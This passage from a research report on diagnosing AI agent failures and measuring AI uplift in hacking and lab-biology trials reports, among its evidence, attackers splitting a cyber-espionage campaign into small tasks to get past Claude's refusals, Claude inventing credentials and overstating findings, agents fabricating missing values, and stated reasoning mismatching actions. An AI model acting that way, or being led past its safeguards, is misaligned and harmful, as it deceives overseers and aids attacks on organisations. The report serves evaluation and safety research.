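The second result counts as lost state. A fresh copy can't be expected to know facts that exist only in the target system, such as a password, so the evaluator should give it the passage where the agent first saw the fact.

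If the model knows the command, the evaluator can restore the run to step 46, with its full history, and have the agent choose step 47 20 more times. Nineteen correct choices would mean that the original mistake was a chance error. Eleven would suggest that something in the long history was making the agent less reliable.

None of this shows that step 47 caused the failure. To check, the evaluator continues the run 20 times from just after the wrong command and 20 times with only that command corrected. If 2 of the unchanged runs and 17 of the corrected ones succeed, step 47 was decisive. If the counts are 2 and 4, something else is also wrong, perhaps a mistake with the duplicate titles at step 30.

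The evaluator needs to replay the run with the corrected command and also ask the model the relevant question in isolation. Replay alone can't show whether the agent lacked the knowledge or lost track of it during the run, because the corrected command would fix the run in either case. And a model that fails the isolated question may still have failed the task for some other reason.

### Letting a model find the error

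Labeling failed runs by hand is slow. To build the Who&When benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had three experts spend about 84 hours on 184 failed runs, or nearly half an hour per run. The runs come from 127 multi-agent systems, and each label names the agent responsible and the decisive step. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Given whole transcripts, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the right step more often when it read one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

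The prompts and the labels caused part of the problem. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and included the human annotators' guidance in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder part of Who&When rose from 6% to 24%. The newer GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 runs whose labels they trusted, but in only 7% of the 14 whose labels they doubted.

Fuller records also help models find the cause of a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures along with everything each agent had received as input. A model found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with the complete record, but only 17% of the time without the inputs and details of the system's setup. Letting it rerun parts of the failed run raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only six or seven failures.

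Better general-purpose models still misidentify the step that caused the failure in most long runs. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on transcripts of 20 to 200 steps. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. A much smaller model that they trained on human labels outperformed all six. The benchmarks differ too much to show a trend in accuracy since 2025.

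A model may be more useful for counting failures across many runs. In Who&When, GPT-4o and the experts blamed the same agent most often, although many of GPT-4o's individual answers were wrong. An evaluator could use a model to find the stage of an attack where most runs seem to fail, then have people read those transcripts.

### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how errors begin. They traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. Half of these faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs taken from Who&When, the fault came before the step experts had called decisive, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the false assumption the agent later acted on.

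Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults, invented facts or results for 26%, and misread or ignored observations for 11%. Missing knowledge may have caused more of these faults than it appears, because a transcript can show that an agent had the relevant facts without showing that it knew the relevant technique. An agent may also invent a fact because it lacks the real one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes research in which models left without a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it.

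In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. More facts might not have helped these agents much, since they were already ignoring some.

Wang and colleagues also judged that an independent reviewer of the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43%. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These judgements come from reading the transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. Claude did the labelling, and the study does not report how well its labels agreed with those of human coders.

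Their text search, which required no judgement, showed that in 26 of the 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs. Hazardous tasks probably set off such filters more often, so an evaluator should search for these crashes before coding anything else.

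Published lists of failure types are a poor substitute for tracing the cause. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types in three groups: problems with specifications, misalignment between agents, and poor checking. It is based on runs of seven multi-agent systems and is widely used, but many of its labels describe symptoms. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs, in which the failure had begun in five different ways, including 16 with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact and 4 with a misread observation. An evaluator who knew only the label couldn't tell whether to supply a fact or shorten the task.

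Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and sorted more than 60 named errors into six clusters: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination, safety, and measurement flaws. Their review is narrative, so it doesn't show how often each cause occurs. It has a cluster for long tasks but none for missing knowledge. If an agent made up a missing value, the error would therefore fall under tool use, and a reader of the six headings could easily conclude that agents rarely lack facts.

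### Why labels alone are weak evidence

The most common failure label may not identify what is holding the agent back. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent has a 2% chance of slipping at each one, and step 90 requires a fact it can't obtain. About 83% of runs will end in a slip before step 90, so most failures will be labeled as slips. Yet eliminating slips would leave the success rate at zero, while supplying the fact would raise it to about 13%.

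Longer runs also offer more chances for every kind of error, because they contain more steps to get wrong, more details to lose and more points at which the agent might need something it doesn't know. An evaluator who finds more lost-state errors in long runs than in short ones should divide each count by the number of steps or, better, by the number of times the agent had to recall something.

The position of the error can also wrongly suggest that length was not the limit, because the realised horizon includes steps wasted after the error. Zhao and colleagues found that half of all failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, passed the point of no return by about step 12 and shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The runs averaged around 35 steps, so an error at step 7 looks early, but if the task requires only 15 steps, the agent is almost halfway through.

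Zhao and colleagues attribute most failures to "epistemic errors", a broad term for problems with what the agent knows or believes. The term doesn't separate missing knowledge from other causes of failure, since an agent can hold a false belief because it never saw a fact or because it misread it.

A model generates its explanations as text, and they may not describe the computation that produced its action, even when it writes something like "I forgot the option". Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between stated reasoning and action in 43 of their 95 runs. That doesn't reveal what the models were computing, but it is reason enough to check an explanation against what the agent did and how a fresh copy answers.

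Failed runs also don't show the knowledge gaps that an agent worked around. An agent that doesn't know one way into a system may find another, and the missing technique won't appear as a cause of failure until someone closes the second route. A run that stops at stage three also doesn't show what the agent would have lacked at stage seven.

The evaluator should code successful runs as well as failed ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of its successful runs and more than half of its failed ones. An evaluator who read only the failed runs might have concluded that repetition caused the failures.

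### Replaying the run

Replay tests a claim about the cause by changing the suspected step and letting the agent continue. Ma and colleagues built a system that splits a failed run into separate attempts, guesses the error in each, edits the instructions at that point, and runs the rest three times. Across three sets of web and research tasks, they tested 234 suspected errors:

| Result | Suspected errors |
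|---|---|
| At least two of three reruns succeeded | 49 |
| The agents followed the edit and got further, but still failed | 16 |
| The agents followed the edit and got little or no further | 46 |
| Inconclusive | 123 |

More than half the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one run, the system instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, they could solve three of the inconclusive cases. A coder reading the original transcripts might well have attributed those failures to bad planning.

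In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced single steps in failed runs with small corrections, which they report repaired 555 of 1,299 runs, or 43%. The rate was highest for school arithmetic, at 52%, and lowest for a set of hard web-search questions, at 22%. They attribute the low rate to gaps in what the agents had retrieved, which a local correction can't fill. A knowledge gap should produce this result, but they reran only the programming tasks. For the others, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked.

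Replay is complicated because a model may choose differently each time. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses this variation by having the agent redo a step without any correction and measuring how often the run still ends badly. Redoing an early step also means redoing every later step, so even a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome. In the library example, a new choice at step 47 could prevent the failure, but rewording the announcement at step 48 probably couldn't. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

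A run can also fail for more than one reason. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs. Correcting either fault alone might leave such a run failing, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that neither fault caused the failure. Correcting them together would avoid this, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of faults.

An evaluator can separate forgetting from ignorance by replaying the transcript and varying what the agent receives just before the failed step. Some runs add nothing, some add a reminder to look back at an earlier step, and some add the fact the agent needs. Suppose the agent succeeds 15% of the time with nothing added and 75% of the time with the fact. If the reminder raises success to 70%, the agent already had what it needed, but if the reminder raises it only to 20%, the agent was probably missing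 knowledge.

This testing takes a lot of compute. Testing five suspect steps in each of 40 failed runs, with 20 corrected and 20 unchanged continuations per step, takes 8,000 partial runs. Testing only the most likely step in each run takes 1,600. The evaluator must also have saved the state of the whole environment at each step, not just the messages. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published Who&When transcripts because they lacked this saved state, so they had to collect new failures. In a real incident, the agent's actions may already have changed systems that nobody can restore.

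## Dividing the work between people and AI in hacking tests

An evaluator can start a new run in which a person takes over part of the work, instead of replaying a failed run. In a role-split design, the evaluator runs the same task under several divisions of labour and compares the success rates.

| Condition | Chooses the steps | Carries them out | Keeps track of progress | What it suggests if it succeeds where AI alone fails |
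|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | AI | AI | AI | (Baseline) |
| Person alone | Person | Person | Person | The person may not need the AI |
| Expert plans, AI executes | Expert | AI | Expert | The AI lacked knowledge or a workable plan |
| AI plans, person executes | AI | Person | AI | The AI couldn't carry out steps it could describe |
| AI executes, non-expert keeps track | AI | AI | Non-expert | The AI was losing its place, a limit on length |

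The expert in this table does two jobs. Anyone who picks each next step also has to remember what the AI has already done, so the AI may be benefiting from the expert's memory more than from the expert's knowledge. The non-expert condition helps to separate the two. Here are two imaginary agents on the same task:

| Condition | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10% | 10% |
| Non-expert alone | 0% | 0% |
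| Expert plans, AI executes | 75% | 75% |
| AI executes, non-expert keeps track | 15% | 65% |

Y does nearly as well with a helper who knows nothing about hacking as it does with an expert, so its main problem is keeping track of the task. X probably lacks knowledge or can't plan. An evaluator who tried only the expert would think the two agents had the same problem.

The non-expert helper's job has to be narrow for this to work. The helper might copy every password and machine name the agent finds into a list, give the agent the whole list every 20 steps, and restart it from the list if it stops. The helper should not choose which passwords matter, because that would be planning. Restarts also give the agent extra tries, so the agent working alone should get the same number of automatic restarts and the same token budget.

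A short script could probably do this job too. If so, an attacker could easily remove the limit on task length, whereas an attacker who needs an expert planner has to recruit one.

The legacy system in *Big Enough to Break Out* is a rare example of an AI planning and a person executing. The operator ran each command that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 proposed and returned the full output, including errors. The operator couldn't choose actions, correct the model or change the plan, and could stop a command early only if its output showed repeated failures. The system never finished two of the three target machines, but it completed about half the subtasks on those two.

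The newer system, running Claude Opus 4.8 without an operator, solved all three. The model, scaffold and memory also changed, so this result doesn't show that the operator held the older system back. Running Kimi K2.5 in the same scaffold, with software executing its commands, would isolate the operator's effect.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

Most studies of people and AI measure uplift and let participants divide the work as they like. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND, a nonprofit research institution, ran for AISI one of the larger trials in hacking. In the trial, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants attempted three attack chains covering network operations, operating systems, and the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Only half had access to AI models,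 which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The gains from AI were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size could produce a statistically insignificant result even if the effect were fairly large. If half the participants were novices, each group would have about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the difference could be up to 22 points either way.

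Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an "execution" boost across all the tasks. The pattern could mean that AI supplied knowledge at the start but couldn't help people sustain a long attack, though it may not be enough to show this.

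However, the same pattern could appear even if AI helped equally at every stage. Suppose 20 of 40 novices pass the opening stage without AI and 32 of 40 pass with it. The extra 12 are probably weaker than the other 20, so they lower the AI group's average at the next stage. Starting some participants from a saved state at that stage would avoid this problem. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this comparison has a similar problem, because those who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it.

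Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, RAND gave the challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the person supervising did little except work around processes that had hung.

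People may have been the limiting factor in 2025. A novice using a chatbot has to know what to ask, copy commands correctly, notice which output matters, and keep going for hours. Even if the AI had all the necessary knowledge, its user could have limited the length of the attack by running out of ideas or losing track.

Or the models may have improved so much that they could now do what neither people nor the older models could. RAND's two studies can't separate these explanations, because the model and the person's role changed together:

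| | People using a chatbot | Agent running its own commands |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No RAND test |
| Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | No RAND test | Solved every challenge |

It would help to test GPT-5 as an agent on the harder chains, or novices using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. If GPT-5 solved the chains, its users were probably holding it back. If the novices still failed, the move from chatbot to agent must have mattered a great deal. The newer model and the move to an agent probably both contributed. In Irregular's tests in mid-to-late 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from RAND's trial, each solved nine of ten web challenges as agents. This suggests that the older models could do more by themselves than RAND's participants achieved with them, although the challenges were different.

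A trial can fill one of these cells from the start by testing the AI alone alongside the people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this for computer-based biology tasks, comparing experts, novices, novices with AI, and AI alone.

Carry-over between models also made it harder to compare them in RAND's follow-up. One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, an accidental head start that saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about attackers, who might exploit systems that someone else has already broken into.

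### People and agents with the same models

A 2026 study of a live, on-site capture-the-flag contest comes closer to separating the person's contribution from the model's. Its 41 participants could use an AI assistant that the researchers built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers then tested four autonomous agents, using the same three models, on 17 challenges from the contest.

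The best agent, a commercial one running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95.32. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, enough for third. The researchers concluded that people's poor prompts and missing context often limited the results more than the models' reasoning did.

The chat logs partly support this. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction like "solve this". Participants rejected fewer than 1% of the commands that the AI suggested, and typically returned the output within 23 seconds. Many had drifted into carrying out the AI's plan, although nobody had assigned them that role. Participants with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their recorded tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. But the participants with more AI expertise may also have been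 better at hacking, and one person labeled all the logs.

Removing the person didn't guarantee a good result either. The number of challenges solved, out of 17, depended heavily on the scaffold:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU's hacking agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

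The AI entry in second place was the best of 12 combinations of model and agent, each of which had up to three attempts per challenge. It used Sonnet 4.5, and the Cybench agent solved a quarter as many challenges with the same model. The two weaker agents had restrictive tools, some of which couldn't hold an interactive connection to a website. Whether a person using a chatbot does better than the AI alone may therefore depend on which agent the evaluator picks.

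The commercial agent's developers later had it retry the five challenges it had failed, and helped it as it worked. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it ahead of every human team. In one of the two, the agent kept trying to open a program with a graphical window on a system with no display. A helper told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the code after it had verified one part.

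Of these three interventions, one corrected the plan, another fixed the environment, and the last suggested where to search. Together they made the run succeed, but we can't tell which of them was necessary. The agent also got another attempt, so the researchers would need to rerun all five challenges without help to see how many it might have solved anyway.

A much larger contest, NeuroGrid, had 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. This fits the idea that AI mostly supplies what weaker hackers lack.

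A ceiling on scores could produce the same result, since a team that already solves 40% of the challenges can't triple its score. Teams also chose whether to enter with AI, and the top 5% of the AI teams is only six teams. The figures come from Hack The Box, whose platform hosted the contest.

### Who did what in real attacks

Some attackers have already divided their work with AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, which the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The report is the company's own account of the misuse of its product, not an experiment.

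Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions: when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The attackers built software that divided the attack into smaller tasks, stored its state and combined results from many sessions. Claude also wrote files recording what it had found, which let the operators resume work after interruptions. This is close to the condition where a non-expert keeps track, except that the software did most of the tracking and the people in charge were skilled.

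Claude's 80% to 90% share of the work doesn't show how well it would have done without the human operators, because a two-minute decision may save a run that would otherwise fail. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that didn't work, so someone had to check its claims. But the operators may have kept some approvals for themselves out of caution, even where Claude would have chosen correctly. Finding out how much their decisions mattered would require runs with the approvals removed, or with a non-expert giving them.

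Dividing the attack into small tasks also helped the attackers get past Claude's refusals, because each task looked legitimate by itself. An evaluator who saw only the division of labour might mistake it for evidence that Claude couldn't manage a longer task.

In another case, the person contributed much less expertise. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions recovered from a compromised server. The attacker often gave vague instructions, such as "recon this", and let Claude find the weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. OALABS researchers analysed the logs and concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack.

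These logs are good evidence that an expert planner isn't always necessary, but they can't establish a success rate because the easiest targets may account for most of the 14 breaches. The logs also survive only because the attacker carelessly left them on someone else's machine.

Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Knowing many techniques no longer seems to separate experts from beginners much. But the count doesn't measure how well the techniques worked, or whether the user could combine them into a complete attack.

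### Keeping helpers to their roles

A human helper is harder to control than a hint in a prompt. Someone assigned to run the AI's commands may correct a typing error without thinking, and someone keeping notes may put the useful password at the top of the list. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, the operator had to describe the screen whenever a step needed a graphical interface, and even an honest description means choosing what to mention.

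*An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) found that human feedback significantly reduced failures, which were most often empty answers, wrong flags and command-line errors. A single measure of "human feedback" mixes help with execution, such as pointing out a misspelt command, with explanations of why an answer is wrong, which may supply knowledge.

The evaluator can give the helper a script with a short list of permitted replies, and log everything else the helper types or does. As with live expert hints, another person should classify these interventions without knowing the test's result. The evaluator can also plant a few harmless mistakes in the AI's proposed commands. A helper who silently fixes them is probably fixing real mistakes too. If the helper's role is simple enough, a program should do it instead.

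Communication also uses session time and fills the agent's context. A helper who takes two minutes to answer each of 120 messages uses up half of an eight-hour session. To measure these effects, the evaluator can run a condition where the helper replies at the same intervals but only tells the agent to continue. The evaluator should set separate budgets for the agent's steps and the helper's time, so that a slow helper doesn't cut off the agent's work.

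Novices often can't judge the advice they get. They may abandon a correct suggestion after a small error, or follow a wrong one for an hour. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, said participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and some said participants can also rely on it too much. One remedy is to train both groups in using AI tools before the trial, so that the training doesn't cause a difference between their results. But the results then apply to attackers with such training. Laboratory trials have a further difficulty because their results also depend on participants' physical skill.

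People also learn between tasks. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped 62 of its staff, both novices and experts, to hack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), everyone did one challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the AI too. The study found no significant uplift. In this design, practice on the first challenge could make the AI look useful when it wasn't, while tiredness could hide a real benefit.

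A crossed order deals with this by giving equal numbers of people each of four schedules:

| Group | First challenge | Second challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with AI | B without AI |
| 2 | A without AI | B with AI |
| 3 | B with AI | A without AI |
| 4 | B without AI | A with AI |

Practice, tiredness and differences between the challenges then affect both conditions about equally. Learning from the AI is harder to balance, because people in groups 1 and 3 keep what they learned when they lose access. If such learning seems likely, the evaluator can compare only the first challenges, but this discards half the data.

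Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that Meta's study could detect only large effects because success varied so much between people. Detecting a rise in completion from 20% to 30% would normally take about 290 people in each group, several times as many as RAND had. Agents are much cheaper to rerun, but 40 runs with one expert are evidence about only that expert, who may be unusually good at guiding an AI. The evaluator should therefore have several experts each work in every condition.

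The model may also change during a long trial. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, and they describe standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure among the emerging solutions. Keeping old versions of the models and scaffolds available would let an evaluator later run a test condition that was missed, such as the one with 2025 models working as agents in RAND's studies.

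## Laboratory trials with novices, where physical skill also counts

In a hacking test, software can take over any step a person does badly, but in most biology laboratories a person still has to measure the liquids and keep the cells alive. A novice can follow correct instructions in order for weeks and still fail because bacteria contaminated the cells. In that case the AI neither lacked a fact nor lost track of a long task, so the evaluator also has to consider whether the novice's physical skill was the limit.

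One more term in the earlier formula can represent it. If a project has *r* manual steps and the novice gets each of them right with probability *s*, then

P = q^m × p^n × s^r

Suppose a novice gets all the manual steps right 10% of the time. An AI with perfect knowledge and endurance could raise the success rate to at most 10%, unless its advice also improved the novice's technique.

### Skill that is hard to write down

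Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people find hard to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe several forms of it. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory, "weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, and "communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a team that works together. An AI may be able to supply the weak form, so for an evaluator, lacking it is close to lacking ordinary knowledge, but muscle memory takes practice even with an AI's instructions.

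Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also builds tests for AI models, estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. They estimate that learning to run a protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They conclude that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection against misuse, because the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. Part of their evidence is that many students learn those skills, though most of those students have teachers.

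### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked alone, without a teacher, in a real laboratory. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in mid-2025. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off.

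The participants attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

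| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row was the main measure, on which five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. Even there, the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (one-sided P = 0.059), though it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

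Because successes were so rare, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction in success and more than a doubling. They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

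More than half of the novices in the internet group kept cells healthy through the whole task without a teacher or an AI. The researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills, but fewer than one in five of these novices managed the cloning or the virus production.

### What the overall result can hide

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%, so it could easily have missed a worrying effect.

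The overall figure also depends on a few strong participants. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so anyone who passed both cloning and virus production had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two were unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have passed both. The actual figures were two to three times higher, so some people must have been good at all the tasks. These people may need an AI least. An AI that helped many weaker novices through one task would barely change the number who passed all three.

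Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects by splitting every task except pipetting into steps, 22 in all. At every step except the last step of cloning, the share of people who completed it was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. (Active Site's summary reports this for 16 of 17 steps.) Using a statistical model, they estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

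However, these aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fourth step has also passed the first three. If AI only encouraged more people to begin, the AI group could stay ahead at every later step without any more help. A more useful measure is the share of people reaching a given step who go on to finish. In the cloning task, 22 people with AI and 18 without it made at least one acceptable DNA construct. Of these, 12 with AI and 14 without it finished the task. The difference could be chance, or AI may have helped weaker participants reach a stage they couldn't get past, as it may have done in RAND's hacking trial.

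### Wrong choices before the bench work

In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way of joining them before starting the bench work. By the original count, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so poor bench skills looked like the main obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. This is how the last attempts of those 60 people turned out:

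| Last attempt | People |
|---|---|
| Wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | 4 |
| Workable choice, failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who failed, 31 were following a plan that couldn't have worked. The success rate for the bench work itself, which had appeared to be 21% (12 of 56), could be as high as 41% (12 of 29). The models also gave a good deal of incorrect advice in the chats.

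The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. The recount also covers only the AI group, and a matching count for the internet group would show whether people made these mistakes less often without AI. Still, the recount suggests that a large part of the failure was not due to manual skill. The participants already had the DNA sequences, so they mainly lacked insight into which pieces fit together, rather than facts.

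Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. No comparable bench trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026.

### Written tests and written protocols

Models do far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology experiments. One of the trial's authors notes in an article for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The novices had access to o3. In another test, ProtocolQA, a model must work out how to fix a published protocol that has had a step altered or removed. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as 82 multiple-choice questions.

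A simple lack of textbook knowledge is therefore unlikely to have held these novices back. But the expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice has to do both, then judge whether the answer makes sense. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accordingly treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

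Some of the model's ability is lost when novices use it, even on tasks without lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the models often did better alone than with a novice asking the questions. Novices with AI were still 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The 4.16 isn't directly comparable with the 1.42 from lab work, because answering a question correctly is a much smaller task than growing cells for weeks.

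Some trials fall between short questions and bench work, asking participants to write a complete protocol but not to carry it out. Anthropic ran one for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, with trained biologists instead of novices. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and none produced a complete protocol. The average with the older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, fewer than with Opus 4.6, so a difference of one failure may not mean much. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the VCT, compared with 22% for experts.

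Manual skill can't explain those 4.3 failures. The model may have had some facts wrong, the participants may have accepted bad answers, or the protocol may have been too long for anyone to keep consistent. One check would be to give the model each faulty section by itself and ask it to find and correct the problem. If it corrected nearly all of them, it probably had the knowledge but struggled to put a long document together.

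Interpreting results is another skill that evaluators can test without a lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. A model that does well on the VCT but misreads a real, ambiguous image could mislead a novice despite its knowledge.

None of this shows that the length of the work was the problem in the lab. Hong and colleagues presented the core tasks as separate challenges, and staff supplied some of the materials for virus production. The 5.2% is the share of people who passed three tests within eight weeks, and participants didn't have to build each stage on their own earlier work. Some of those who failed may have run out of time. To find a limit on length, a trial would have to hold advice and manual skill fixed and vary how much work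 participants must carry through.

### The missing groups

A larger trial could add groups that each replace one part of what the novice or the AI does. Here are imaginary results for three projects, each held back by something different:

| Group | Poor manual skill | Wrong advice | Losing track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice's hands, AI advice | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Technician's hands, AI advice passed on by a novice | 75% | 15% | 15% |
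| Novice's hands, expert coach | 15% | 70% | 65% |
| Novice's hands, AI advice, every stage tested apart | 10% | 10% | 60% |

In the second row, a novice still asks the AI for advice, but a skilled technician does the bench work. The technician doesn't talk to the AI directly, because then the success rate could rise from better questions as well as better bench skills. Like a helper in a hacking test, the technician has to follow instructions even when they look wrong, and log any departure. A few technicians should also work from an expert's plan, to check that the project is possible with the time and materials provided.

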